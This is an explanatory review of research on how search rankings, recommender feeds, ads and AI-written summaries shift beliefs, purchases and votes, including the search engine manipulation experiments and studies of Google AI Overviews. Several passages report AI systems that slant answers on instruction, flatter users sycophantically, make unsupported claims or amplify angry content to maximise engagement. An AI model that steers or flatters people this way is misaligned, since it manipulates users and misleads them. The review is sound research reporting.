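# How AI systems influence public opinion and markets through advertising, recommendation and search ranking

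## What counts as influence over opinion or a market, and how is it measured?

Search engines, social media feeds, online advertising systems and AI chatbots are the main automated systems that select what people see when they look for news, products or advice. Because there is far more available than anyone could read or compare, these systems show a small part of it in some order or condense it into a written answer. The selection, order and wording can change what people believe, what they buy and how they vote. Researchers tried to measure this kind of influence long before these systems existed. *Persuasion* (DellaVigna and Gentzkow, 2009), a survey of the evidence, covers studies as old as one from 1926, in which Harold Gosnell gave 3,000 voters a card reminding them to register and gave 2,700 others no card.

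### Four channels

When someone types "best coffee maker" into Google, software estimates how likely each page is to be what the searcher wants, partly from what earlier searchers clicked, and sorts the links by that score. This automatic ordering by a predicted score is called a ranking. When someone opens TikTok without searching for anything, the videos come from a recommender system, which is software that picks and orders items for a user who did not ask for them. It scores each video by predicting whether this user will keep watching, like the video or share it. An advertisement for a coffee maker that appears between two videos is sponsored, meaning that somebody paid to promote it. An ad auction, an automatic sale that runs each time a page or feed loads, picked it from the competing bids, usually by combining each bid with the predicted chance that this user will click or buy.

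The newest channel is the written answer. A person asks ChatGPT which coffee maker to buy and gets a few names with reasons, or asks Google and gets an AI summary above the links. Both answers come from a large language model (LLM), an AI system that is trained on text and can write answers and hold conversations. An LLM also works by prediction, but it predicts the next piece of text. Developers then adjust it using people's ratings of its answers.

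*Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations* (Malthouse, Lee and colleagues, 2026) explains that a search engine ranks existing pages and a recommender system selects from a platform's stock, while an LLM generates brand names from statistical patterns in its training text. Asking the same question again can produce different brands in a different order. Buyers may never consider a brand that the answer leaves out, even if it would have suited them best.

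### Who does the steering

Every list has an order, so order alone is not evidence of anything improper. Steering here means arranging what people see or are told so that their choices move towards an outcome that someone else favours or that scores higher on the system's objective.

Platform owners can steer markets and opinion. A search company can place its own shopping service above a rival's for reasons other than quality, which competition lawyers call self-preferencing. A chatbot company can decide which political positions its model will argue for. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) point out that this control would give the company leverage even if every campaign had equal access to the model.

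Outsiders can also influence results by paying or by manipulating the system. A seller can bid for search advertisements, rewrite its web pages to rank higher, or buy a sponsored place in a recommendation list. Malthouse and colleagues say that how sellers can influence LLM answers is largely unknown. The only means they identify is the text the models learn from, and how that text presents the brand.

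AI systems can also steer people without anyone intending it. A recommender system tries to maximize a quantity, called its objective, such as minutes watched. If angry political videos hold attention longer, the system will show more of them, even if no employee wanted angrier politics. Malthouse and colleagues call LLMs "emergent choice architects" for a similar reason. Choice architecture is the way a setting presents options, such as which brands a category manager puts at eye level in a shop. An LLM's answer can also present a selection of brands, but one that no person chose.

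A shopper looking at the top result usually cannot tell these cases apart, and for some purposes the difference does not matter. Ben Tappin (2026), in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, notes that the European Union's AI Act prohibits manipulative or deceptive AI techniques, even without intent, if they lead people into significantly harmful decisions they would not otherwise have taken. The harder part of that test is establishing what people would otherwise have done. Influence is always the difference between that baseline and what they did, and as far as Tappin can tell, neither the Act nor its guidelines specify the baseline. It could be no AI at all, a different version of the same AI, or ordinary web searching. Medical researchers face the same problem, since a drug can look good against a placebo and useless against the existing treatment.

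### Exposure times effect

The total effect of a message, measured as the number of people whose choice it changed, is its exposure multiplied by its effect per person reached. Exposure is how many people see the message, and how often. The effect per person reached is how much the message changes those who see it.

Take an invented country with 10 million voters. One party gets a short, dull message into every voter's feed, and it wins over 1 voter in 200. That is an effect of half a percentage point, a percentage point being the difference between two percentages, so that a rise from 50% to 55% is 5 points. A rival party builds a chatbot that wins over 1 in 10 of the people who talk to it, which makes it 20 times as persuasive, but only 100,000 people ever do. The dull message gains 50,000 votes and the chatbot 10,000. To draw level, the chatbot would need half a million conversations.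 (Where the gained votes come straight from the opponent, the gap between the two parties moves by twice these numbers.)

Tappin argues in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* (2025) that messages vary far more in exposure than in persuasiveness. Popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, whereas a highly persuasive message is rarely tens of times as persuasive as an average one. An average message with a huge audience therefore generally has more influence than a highly persuasive one with an ordinary audience. Hornik (2002) made a similar case about public health campaigns, suggesting that several large heart disease and smoking projects gave inconsistent results because too few people saw enough of their messages. If this is right, ranking matters even when it doesn't make any single item more persuasive,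 because it directly affects how many people see each item.

Chatbots currently have difficulty getting people's attention. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, separate persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and then accepting it. To test the first step, they ran advertisements on Meta's platforms that offered people $1 to talk to a political chatbot. Of the 8,253 users who saw the advertisements, 73 (fewer than 1 in 100) wrote at least two messages to the chatbot.

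The multiplication leaves out time, though. Cunningham (2023), in *The Paradox of Small Effects*, tries to explain why careful studies keep finding that media exposure barely changes attitudes, even though attitudes differ enormously between societies in ways that are hard to explain without media or peers. Cunningham's explanation is that each effect is small but there are a great many of them. This is plausible but very hard to check. Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Persuasion*, found that the effect of one short article or video clip can last up to a week, but concluded that detecting the cumulative effect of repeated exposure to partisan media would take an experiment with an unrealistic number of participants. Nyhan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, expect less accumulation because they think most people will go on consuming little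 political news. They predict that durable change in public opinion at scale will remain difficult even with widespread AI.

### Random assignment and the units of an effect

People who watch partisan videos may already hold partisan views, so comparing viewers with non-viewers mixes up the effect of the videos with the reasons for watching them. Researchers can avoid this by randomly assigning who sees a message. The two groups then differ only by chance beforehand, so in a large enough sample any sizeable difference afterwards comes from the message.

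Hackenburg and colleagues used a design typical of recent work on chatbots. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They were then randomly assigned to a text conversation with an AI persuader, a human persuader, or a control chatbot that discussed a neutral topic. Afterwards they rated the proposal again. The effect is the difference in average final agreement between a persuasion group and the control group, adjusted for participants' initial ratings.

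Hackenburg and colleagues report that gap in percentage points. A 5-point rise in average agreement could mean that everyone moved from 50 to 55, or that one person in ten moved by 50 points and the rest stayed put, so it doesn't show that 5 people in 100 changed sides. Percentage points represent a share of people only when the outcome is yes-or-no, such as a vote or a purchase.

Studies also use different scales, so researchers often compare effects by dividing each one by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the answers spread. A shift of 5 points on a 0–100 scale with a standard deviation of 25 is 0.2 standard deviations, and so is a shift of 0.25 points on a five-point scale with a standard deviation of 1.25. But the same shift looks bigger in a group whose members mostly agreed with one another to begin with.

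### The persuasion rate

Both units can make an effective message look feeble. Suppose a campaign posts letters urging people to vote, and turnout in the group it targeted ends up 1 percentage point above turnout in the control group. That seems a poor return. But suppose also that only 10% of the targeted group ever received a letter, and that 80% would have voted anyway. The persuasion rate, which the economists Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan introduced in 2007 in a study of Fox News, corrects for both facts. It is the share of people who were reached and not already convinced whom the message changed:

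$$f = 100 \times \frac{y_T - y_C}{e_T - e_C} \times \frac{1}{1 - y_0}$$

Here $y_T$ and $y_C$ are the shares of the treatment and control groups who take the action being measured, $e_T$ and $e_C$ are the shares who received the message, and $y_0$ is the share who would have acted without it. For the letters, an example from DellaVigna and Gentzkow, this gives 100 × 0.01 / (0.10 × 0.20) = 50%. The 1-point rise in turnout comes entirely from a tenth of the group, so turnout within that tenth rose by 10 points. Of every 100 people in it, only 20 were not going to vote, and the letter led 10 of them to vote.

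The formula assumes that the message converts a constant fraction $f$ of the unconvinced people it reaches. The share of each group that acts is then $y_0 + e f (1 - y_0)$. Subtracting the control group's equation from the treatment group's and solving for $f$ gives the expression above. Nobody observes $y_0$ directly, so researchers usually substitute the share of the control group that acts, which is a good approximation when few people in that group saw the message or when the effect is small.

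Jun and Lee (2024) state a further assumption in *Learning the Effect of Persuasion via Difference-in-Differences*, that the message backfires on nobody. If a letter brings 10 people to the polls and annoys 4 others into staying at home, the data show a net gain of 6, and the formula gives a figure below the true rate. However, Jun and Lee showed in *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion* (2023) that the usual measure often overstates the true rate. For example, the 80% turnout figure describes the whole targeted group, but if the letters mostly reached people of whom only half would have voted, the letter moved 10 out of 50 non-voters, and the rate is 20% instead of 50%.

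### Why the same effect comes out at different sizes

Evidence about influence comes from three kinds of study. In a laboratory task, people use a search engine or an app that the researchers built, often to make a decision about something they know little about. In a survey experiment, paid respondents see a message or hold a conversation and then answer questions. In a field experiment, researchers change something people encounter in their ordinary lives, such as the advertisements on a real website, and track what those people do afterward. The measured effects can differ greatly between these kinds of study.

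Differences in attention are one reason a video may have less effect outside a survey. Survey respondents have to watch it, while people at home may look at their phones instead. Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of a survey effect would survive if the video ran as a YouTube advertisement that viewers could not skip. The median guess was 14%, and the guesses ranged from 1% to 60%. A 10-point effect in a survey might therefore shrink to 1.4 points, or to anywhere between 0.1 and 6 points. These guesses are opinions, not measurements, and their wide range is probably the most informative thing about them.

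Surveys also differ from real life in timing, since most ask their questions minutes after the message. When Hackenburg and colleagues went back to their participants five to ten months later, they found that the AI persuaders' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Someone who signs up for paid studies and types to a stranger for 14 minutes may also be easier to persuade than someone who would never agree to it. In addition, a survey's control group often sees nothing political, whereas in real life the alternative to one campaign message is frequently another. Tappin notes that recent chatbots have a large effect when the alternative is no persuasion and a smaller one when it is a written message.

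Field experiments can miss some influence, so their lower figures do not necessarily show that other methods exaggerate it. Data from real platforms are noisy, and real campaigns miss many of the people they target. DellaVigna and Gentzkow describe an experiment on more than a million and a half Yahoo users in which only 64% of the people assigned to see a retailer's advertisements saw any. Their purchases were 3% higher than the control group's, but even with that many users the difference was not statistically significant. A field experiment also changes things for its participants and almost nobody else. If a feed influences opinion partly by changing what friends talk about, what newspapers cover or what candidates promise, an experiment that alters the feeds of a few thousand users will miss that part of the feed's influence.

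## Does the order of search results change what people believe and buy?

People mostly click results near the top. Robert Epstein's *America's Digital Shield* (2023) cites an analysis of about 300 million clicks on one search engine, in which 91.5% were on the first page of results, 32.5% on the first result and 17.6% on the second. The last result on page one got 140% more clicks than the first result on page two.

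Higher search results get more attention and are chosen more often partly because search engines try to put the best results first. The rest of their advantage is the position effect, the extra attention or choices an item gets only because it is higher in the list. Eye-tracking studies show that people generally read down a list in order and choose the highest results, even when a lower one fits their search better.

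Epstein thinks that search engines train people to trust the first result. Epstein and Li (2024) write in *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?* that about 86% of searches are for simple facts, and that the right answer almost always appears at the top. Epstein thinks this habit carries over when someone asks an open question, such as whether fracking is safe. In one test he reports, researchers scattered the answers to simple questions at random positions in the list, and politically biased results then had less influence on the participants.

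### Hotels in random order

Click counts alone cannot show whether people choose a top result for its position or its quality. Separating the two requires shuffling the list, which the travel site Expedia did in 2012 and 2013. It showed some people searching for hotels its normal ranking and others a list in random order. Ursu analysed 166,036 of these searches, about a third of them with random lists, in *The Power of Rankings* (dissertation 2016, journal version 2018). In a random list a good hotel is as likely to be 20th as first, so any advantage of the top places comes from position itself.

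A hotel's position in the search results affected whether people clicked on it. A hotel in the first five places was about 6 percentage points more likely to get a click than a similar hotel below 20th place, and the average hotel got a click only about 4% of the time. But once somebody had clicked on a hotel, its position made no difference to whether they booked it.

Hotels listed higher still sold more, but only because more people opened their pages. Ursu estimates that each step up the list added about 0.012 percentage points to a hotel's chance of a booking. The average chance was about 0.3%, so a hotel that moved up ten places would gain roughly 40% more bookings.

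Under Expedia's normal ranking, however, higher hotels got more clicks and also more bookings per click, because Expedia had put the more suitable hotels at the top. A researcher without the random lists could easily have attributed both to position. Ursu estimates that one place in the list is worth $2.64 on average, whereas an earlier estimate from data without random lists was as high as $35.

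Ursu also tested why people click near the top. In most lists, Expedia reserved places 5, 11, 17 and 23 for an advertisement offering an unnamed hotel at a discount. The hotel just below the advertisement got fewer clicks because it was one place further down, even though its order among the hotels was the same. Ursu concludes that people on Expedia click less on lower hotels because reaching them takes effort, rather than because they believe those hotels are worse. This does not quite fit Epstein's explanation, though comparing hotel prices differs from asking a search engine who would make the better prime minister.

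Expedia released only searches with at least one click and included a disproportionate number that ended in a booking, so the figures describe people who were already fairly interested. Ursu argues that this distorts the absolute numbers but not the comparison between positions.

*Heterogeneous Position Effects and the Power of Rankings* (Greminger, 2022) reanalyses the same random lists and finds that a higher position helps cheap hotels and hotels with attractive features much more than others. This limits how far a site can profit by pushing expensive rooms, since the top place does little for a hotel that few people want. In Greminger's model, a ranking designed to maximise revenue raised it by up to 14.93% over a random ranking and left consumers 0.92% better off. The best possible ranking for consumers improved their welfare by only 0.98%.

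The welfare estimates are much less certain than the click counts. Using the same Expedia data, Ursu estimated that a ranking based on consumers' preferences would almost double their welfare compared with Expedia's own ranking, which should be harder to improve on than a random one. Greminger's revenue result also assumes that the site takes the same commission from every hotel. A site that earns more on some products has a stronger reason to favour them.

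### Experiments with undecided voters

Epstein and Ronald Robertson asked in 2015 whether the order of search results can change votes as well as bookings. They ran five randomised experiments with 4,556 undecided voters in the United States and India, and called what they found the search engine manipulation effect.

Each of the first three experiments had 102 participants in San Diego. Epstein and Robertson gave them short biographies of Julia Gillard and Tony Abbott, the main candidates in Australia's 2010 election, and asked which they would vote for. Hardly any participants knew anything about either candidate. They then had up to 15 minutes on Kadoodle, a mock search engine that gave everyone the same 30 real search results, spread over five pages. One group saw the results most favourable to Gillard first and those most favourable to Abbott last. A second group saw the reverse order,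 and a control group saw an order that favoured neither. Afterwards everyone chose a candidate again.

In the first experiment, a quarter of the people in the biased groups showed some awareness of the bias. To hide the bias in the second experiment, the researchers swapped the fourth result with the 27th, so that one result on the first page favoured the other candidate. In the third experiment, they swapped the third result with the 28th, and no participant showed awareness of the bias. They repeated the third version online with 2,100 people from all 50 US states.

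The fifth experiment took place in India during the 2014 general election, with 2,150 people who had not yet voted. Each person saw results favouring Rahul Gandhi, Arvind Kejriwal or Narendra Modi. These voters knew the candidates well, and the effect was much smaller.

Noticing the bias did not seem to protect people from it. In the national online experiment, the 120 people who noticed it shifted somewhat more than the 1,280 who did not, though 120 people are too few to support a firm conclusion about the difference. To avoid suggesting bias, the researchers asked only whether anything about the rankings had bothered people, and they accept that they probably undercounted those who noticed.

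Epstein and Li repeated the experiment on topics other than elections, with 1,137 US residents they recruited in March 2016. Participants searched for information on whether artificial intelligence is useful or dangerous, whether fracking is helpful or dangerous, or whether people are born gay or choose to be. Epstein and Li admitted only people who said they had no strong beliefs on the topic. They did not disguise the bias in the search rankings this time, and between 29% and 50% of people in the biased groups noticed it.

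The table covers only the groups that saw biased search results. The last column shows the rise in the share of people choosing the favoured side, worked out from the published counts.

| Experiment | People | Chose favoured side before | After | Manipulation power | Rise in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Diego, no disguise | 68 | 31 | 46 | 48.4% | 22.1 |
| San Diego, light disguise | 68 | 30 | 49 | 63.3% | 27.9 |
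| San Diego, heavier disguise | 68 | 30 | 41 | 36.7% | 16.2 |
| US online, heavier disguise | 1,400 | 701 | 961 | 37.1% | 18.6 |
| India, real election | 2,150 | 728 | 805 | 10.6% | 3.6 |
| Artificial intelligence | 246 | 124 | 155 | 25.0% | 12.6 |
| Fracking | 286 | 136 | 178 | 30.9% | 14.7 |
| Sexual orientation | 252 | 135 | 159 | 17.8% | 9.5 |

The order of videos seems to have a similar effect. In *The Video Manipulation Effect (VME)*, Epstein and Flores (2024) showed 1,463 US voters sequences of political videos on a YouTube simulator. Sequences that favoured one candidate shifted voting preferences by 51.5% to 65.6%, and the shift was especially strong when the "up next" video also favoured that candidate.

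### What a manipulation power of 25% means

Manipulation power is the percentage rise in the number of people choosing the favoured side after a biased search:

$$MP = 100 \times \frac{x' - x}{x}$$

Here $x$ is the number of people in the biased groups who, before the search, chose the side their results would favour, and $x'$ is the number who chose it afterwards. In the artificial intelligence experiment, this gives 100 × (155 − 124) / 124 = 25%.

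The 31 extra supporters were 12.6% of the 246 people in the biased groups, so support for the favoured side rose from 50.4% to 63.0%. That is a net change of one in eight participants, though a reader who hears "25%" will probably picture a quarter of them changing their minds. The gap between the two sides moved by about 25 points, twice the rise in support.

Manipulation power depends heavily on how many people start on the favoured side. If only 10 of the 246 people had started there and 31 had joined them, it would have been 310%, for the same rise of 12.6 points. In an experiment with two sides and equal groups, $x$ is about half of the participants, so manipulation power is about twice the rise in percentage points. With three candidates it is about three times the rise, so the 10.6% in India corresponds to 3.6 points.

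In *Watching the watchers*, a critique on AlgorithmWatch's site, Zweig points out that Epstein and Robertson define the measure correctly but then describe it as the proportion of undecided voters whom biased rankings can sway, and use it to estimate which elections a search company could decide. Zweig shows that it cannot be a proportion of voters, because it can exceed 100% in a three-candidate race. For India, Zweig estimates that biased results moved between 2% and 4% of all voters, depending on the candidate.

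The study's most quoted figures are weaker still. Epstein and Robertson wrote that biased rankings can shift undecided voters "by 20% or more", and up to 80% in some demographic groups. As Zweig explains, the 20% comes from the India experiment after the researchers removed 56 people who had moved away from the favoured candidate, which raised manipulation power from 10.6% to 19.8%. They argued that a search company would avoid showing biased results to such people, but they could identify these people only from their answers afterwards, while a company would have to guess beforehand. The 80% is for moderate Republicans in the US online experiment, one of many overlapping subgroups. With enough small subgroups, one is likely to look extreme by chance.

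Zweig also objects that opinions shifted in the control groups. In the US online experiment, support for Gillard in the control group rose from 333 to 377 of 700 people, so some of the Gillard group's shift would have happened anyway. This matters for a figure about one candidate, but much less for a figure that combines both, because a general drift towards Gillard exaggerates the effect in one biased group and hides some of it in the other. Comparing the groups after the search avoids the problem, and the difference is very large for a change in the order of 30 links. Gillard had the support of 70% of people whose results favoured her, 54% of the control group and 33% of people whose results favoured Abbott.

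### From Kadoodle to an election

In The Daily Beast's *Could Google Rig the 2016 Election?* (2015), the statisticians Andrew Gelman and Kaiser Fung wrote that they had expected to find noise in the 2015 study. All 60 comparisons they counted went in the predicted direction. They accept the laboratory effect but doubt that it is much evidence about elections. The participants gave an opinion, searched because the researchers told them to, and then gave their opinion again. They could reasonably assume they were supposed to update it, and they had no other information.

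Epstein and Robertson partly answered this with the India experiment, where real voters faced competing campaigns and the effect shrank but did not vanish. They also reasonably argue that people without firm views are the right ones to study, because undecided voters can settle close elections. But an undecided voter in a real campaign usually knows far more about the candidates than a Californian knows about Tony Abbott. Even in the US online experiment, manipulation power was 38.7% among people who knew little about the candidates and 19.3% among those who knew more.

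None of the experiments in the table checked whether the new opinions lasted. Epstein and Robertson acknowledge that the effect may be temporary, but argue that a search company could show people biased results hundreds of times over a campaign. *The “multiple exposure effect” (MEE)*, a later study from Epstein's group, reports that repeated exposure to similarly biased content can produce increasingly large shifts. Whether those shifts last is a separate question, however, and the effects of the persuasive chatbots that Hackenburg and colleagues tested mostly faded within months.

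The most informative challenge came from an independent experiment, *This Is Not What We Ordered*, in which Draws, Tintarev and colleagues (2021) noted that the earlier studies had not separated two possible explanations. When Kadoodle put pro-Gillard pages first, those pages also made up all or nearly all of the first page of results. Participants might have given more weight to whatever they read first, or they might have read more pages on one side.

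Draws and colleagues gave people with mild opinions ten search results on one of five debated topics, such as whether zoos should exist. Each set had equal numbers of results for and against, and only the order differed, with three levels of bias. Most participants changed their attitudes after reading, but the amount of change did not differ between the orders. An unplanned analysis suggested that people moved towards whichever side made up most of the results they opened.

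One null result cannot rule out a small effect of order, but it fits well with the Expedia data, where position affected which hotels people opened and did not otherwise affect which one they chose. If ranking changes opinions in the same way, a search engine can influence someone much less when their first page of results contains both sides.

The last objection is that much of the evidence comes from one group. Epstein and Li say that researchers have partly or fully replicated the effect many times, and cite fifteen papers. Epstein is an author of eight of them, including one about whether people disclose personal information when they have to click. Another of the fifteen is the experiment by Draws and colleagues. However, independent teams have found that biased results shift opinions about medical treatments and vaccination.

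### What Google shows and what people choose

In the Kadoodle experiments, at least five of the six results on the first page favoured one side. Audits, which test a system from outside by collecting what it shows users, have not found such one-sided pages for American politicians. Stanford News (2019) describes an audit by Metaxa and colleagues of Google results for candidates in the 2018 congressional elections. Most of the news sources were centrist. The researchers found clusters of highly partisan sources on the left and especially on the right, but no overall bias for either party.

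For *Searching for Elected Officials* (2025), Wan, Guo and colleagues ran daily searches from every congressional district for members of the House of Representatives, from September to December 2020. A small number of mainstream sources dominated the 20.1 million results pages they collected. The researchers included Robertson, Epstein's co-author in 2015.

Users also choose much of what they read. *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search* (2022) uses search and browsing data from real users in 2018 and 2020. The differences in the partisan news that Google showed to different groups were small and inconsistent, and partly came from what people had typed. The differences in what people chose to read were clearer. Strong Republicans followed links to more right-leaning news than independents did, and strong Democrats followed links to more left-leaning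 news.

*Cognitively Biased Users Interacting with Algorithmically Biased Results in Whole-Session Search* (2024) reports a laboratory study in which people made three searches in a row on a debated topic. Some participants' opinions shifted in the direction of the biased results. Others picked out results that agreed with their views, wherever these appeared in the list, and at least one read opposing views without changing their mind.

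Ranking can still matter in real searches. *Search engine effects on news consumption* (2022) found that ranking mattered more than familiarity with the outlet when people chose what news to read. It also found that visitors who reached news sites through Google were more politically mixed than those who came by other routes, the opposite of what would be expected if search mainly separated people by their politics.

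Google denies re-ranking results to influence its users, and Epstein admits in *Search Engine Agendas*, an article in Communications of the ACM, that there is no evidence of any search company trying to manipulate election results this way. Epstein and Flores claim to have found substantial political bias in 2020, when their group recorded what search engines and YouTube showed 1,735 registered voters in four swing states. They think the bias may have been enough to shift millions of votes. That estimate depends on how much biased content changes opinions and how much those changes in opinion affect votes, and the Kadoodle experiments give only a rough guide to the first.

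## What changes when the search engine writes the answer itself?

An AI summary puts one written account above the links, and many readers don't open any of them. With only a list of links, readers have to open pages and draw their own conclusions.

### From a query to one answer

When someone types "what should I know about raw milk?" into Google, the software first determines whether to show a summary. Google says it shows one when AI adds something to the ordinary results and it has high confidence in the answer, and that it holds back on sensitive, dangerous or rapidly changing topics. It does not publish the criteria. If the query qualifies, the software retrieves web pages and selects some as sources. A custom version of Gemini, Google's LLM, then writes one answer from them, with links to the pages behind its claims. This method, retrieval-augmented generation, should produce fewer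 invented facts than a chatbot working only from its training.

The choice of sources can slant a summary before Gemini writes it. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 trending US searches on Google in March and April 2026 and collected 7,583 summaries. The median summary cited eight pages. On average, 29.8% of the websites a summary cited did not appear on the first page of ordinary results, so the software evidently uses different criteria to pick sources than to rank links. Outsiders who plant material for AI systems to repeat are trying to get it picked as a source.

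Order and wording can tilt the answer too. A model that condenses eight pages into a few paragraphs must leave out most of their content. It can put raw milk's supposed benefits before the risk of infection, or call that risk "rare" where another writer would have said "serious", without stating anything false.

Some claims in the summaries are inaccurate, or at least can't be traced to the cited pages. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery used another LLM to split the summaries into 98,020 claims and compare each with the full text of the cited pages. The pages did not support 11% of the claims. Most of these claims did not appear on any cited page, but cited pages contradicted 2.7% of all claims. The 11% figure is probably too high, because the researchers could not check cited social media posts, and because some pages, such as weather forecasts, had changed by the time they looked. If the social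 media posts supported every claim they might have supported, the figure would fall to about 5.3%. At 11%, the average summary contains about 1.4 unsupported claims, though 42% of summaries contained none. About 6% of claims in political summaries were unsupported, a lower share than in most summaries.

### One-sided summaries on a balanced page

Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, tested how a slanted AI summary affects readers. They showed each of 2,004 US adults a mock results page about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Every page listed 12 results in random order, with four on benefits, four on harms and four neutral. A control group of 396 people saw only these results. Everyone else also saw a 100-word AI summary, at the top or in the middle of the page, that stressed either the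 benefits or the harms. The LLM that wrote the summaries used only what was already on the page, so the control group had access to the same information.

Participants then rated the practice on six-point scales, such as harmful to beneficial. Summaries stressing benefits raised the ratings by 0.25 standard deviations compared with the control group, and summaries stressing harms lowered them by 0.27. Each shift was about 0.4 points, so the ratings of people who had read opposite summaries of the same 12 results differed by nearly 0.8 points on average.

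The summaries had smaller effects on what people intended to do and which policies they supported. Summaries stressing harms shifted both by a little over 0.2 standard deviations. Summaries stressing benefits shifted them by less than 0.1, which could be due to chance. A summary at the top changed attitudes more than one in the middle, but placement made no reliable difference to intentions or policy support.

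Summaries that stressed benefits swayed people more if they knew little about the topic, while summaries that stressed harms changed attitudes about equally regardless of how much people knew. People who generally trusted AI more also tended to change their attitudes more. The evidence on the effect of knowledge is a little weak because participants rated their own knowledge after reading the page.

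This result fits that of Draws and colleagues, whose participants seemed to move towards whichever side made up most of what they read. A one-sided summary changes that balance even when the links below are evenly split. But participants in the summary experiment could not click on anything, typically finished the study in under five minutes, and gave their opinions immediately. The researchers also made the summaries one-sided on purpose, so the experiment measures what a slanted summary can do, not how often Google's summaries are slanted.

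### The answer box before AI

Google began showing a single answer above some of its search results in 2014, years before it had an LLM to write one. Epstein, Lee and colleagues (2022) studied these answer boxes in *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)*, using Kadoodle and the same two Australian candidates. In one experiment, the search results alternated between pro-Gillard and pro-Abbott pages, and 119 of the 177 participants also saw a box that called one candidate "the better candidate". Among them, manipulation power was 38.6%, a rise of roughly 19 percentage points. Votes did not change significantly among the 58 people who saw no box.

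The box added little when the results below it already leaned the same way. In a separate experiment with 421 people, manipulation power was 44.1% for biased results alone and 48.7% for biased results with a matching box, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But people who saw a box clicked on fewer results, 3.35 on average compared with 4.25.

The 38.6% figure should be treated with some caution. Although participants' votes moved, their ratings of how likeable and trustworthy the candidates were did not change significantly in the box's favour. Some participants may simply have repeated the only recommendation they had received about two candidates they didn't know. Those who noticed the bias also moved much less than the others (12.5% against 44.4%), though there were only 23 of them. With biased search results, people who noticed the bias had moved more than those who didn't.

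In a third experiment, 1,138 people questioned a simulated voice assistant, which gave no list of links. One biased answer produced a manipulation power of 43.8%, and six produced 65.8%. These are large effects, but as in the Kadoodle experiments, the participants knew almost nothing about the candidates.

### Accurate answers with a slant

Answers can affect opinions even when they are less blunt than Epstein's boxes. Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026), in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, had 1,912 Americans read about two events, the Seattle General Strike of 1919 and the student protests of 1968 that led to ethnic studies departments. Participants read either Wikipedia's account or a factually accurate one by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. GPT-4o wrote some of its accounts from a neutral request and others under instructions to give them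 a liberal or conservative slant. Participants then gave their views on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate, on a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

| Text read | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | – |
| GPT-4o, neutral request | 3.57 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o, liberal slant | 3.67 | 0.28 |
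| GPT-4o, conservative slant | 3.36 | −0.13 |

The liberal texts moved liberal, moderate and conservative readers, while the conservative texts reliably moved only conservatives. Even when the request was neutral, the resulting text left readers slightly more liberal than Wikipedia did. That difference was only a tenth of a point, though, and Wikipedia is a disputable baseline. The team deliberately chose obscure events, and Karell told PsyPost that well-known ones such as the September 11 attacks would probably have shown no effect (Dolan, 2026, *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs*).

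*AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026) tested how AI search affects attitudes toward ranked-choice voting, a system in which voters put candidates in order of preference. The experiment randomly varied whether the AI search returned information for or against the system, and whether its tone was neutral or highly sycophantic, meaning that it told users what they wanted to hear. Biased information strongly affected attitudes, and sycophancy had a smaller effect of its own. Here too, people who had already come across the topic were less susceptible to both.

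Evidence conflicts on whether trust in AI makes people more susceptible to biased content. In the ranked-choice experiment, people who already trusted AI were less susceptible, but Xu, Dash and colleagues found the opposite. A belief that machines are especially objective or accurate made people more susceptible. "Trust in AI" may cover both that belief and the familiarity that comes from using these systems enough to know their faults, so it is a poor predictor of who is at risk.

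### Fewer visits to the sources

A slanted or mistaken summary would do less damage if readers went on to open the pages it cites. In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) measured how often readers do this. They had 1,065 American desktop Chrome users install a browser extension for two weeks. For 396 people, Google worked as usual. For 374, the extension removed every AI Overview and moved the other results up to fill the gap. Over 95% of the people in these two groups noticed no change or were unsure.

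An AI Overview appeared, or would have appeared, on about 42% of searches. On those searches, people with summaries clicked through to outside websites 0.38 times per search, compared with 0.61 times for people without them. The two groups behaved alike on the remaining searches, as expected if the summaries caused the difference. Agarwal and Sen's revised estimate is that AI Overviews cut clicks on ordinary results by 39.8% and raised the number of searches with no click on any link by 34.5%. People did not search more to compensate.

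Clicks on sponsored results stayed flat, but they were so rare (about 0.02 per search) that the experiment could have missed a modest change. The fall in ordinary clicks came almost entirely from searches with the summary at the very top of the page. Google chooses where the summary appears, so those searches may also differ in other ways.

Readers have to open a cited page to find out whether it supports or contradicts a claim in the summary. In the April draft of the study, 72% of searches with an AI Overview ended without a visit to an outside site, compared with 54% when the extension hid the overview. Links inside the summaries brought only about 8% of all clicks.

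Still, few people were comparing sources carefully before the summaries appeared. Even with the summaries hidden, they opened fewer than one outside page per search on average. Most of them lost a visit to one page and the chance to notice who wrote it and what else it said. They also had less reason to look at the other headlines on the way.

The remaining 295 participants went to AI Mode, Google's conversational search, for every query. They clicked on even fewer outside pages, 0.36 per search compared with 0.52 in the ordinary group. Many dropped out or found ways around the extension, so this comparison is only suggestive.

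### How often voters see a summary

Estimates of how often political searches return an AI summary vary widely. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery found one on 7.5% of trending political searches in the US. In an audit of more than 17,000 Australian results pages from 2025, Shir Weinbrand found summaries on nearly half of political and news searches, according to the ADM+S Centre's *Google AI search summaries vary across political and news searches, study finds* (2026).

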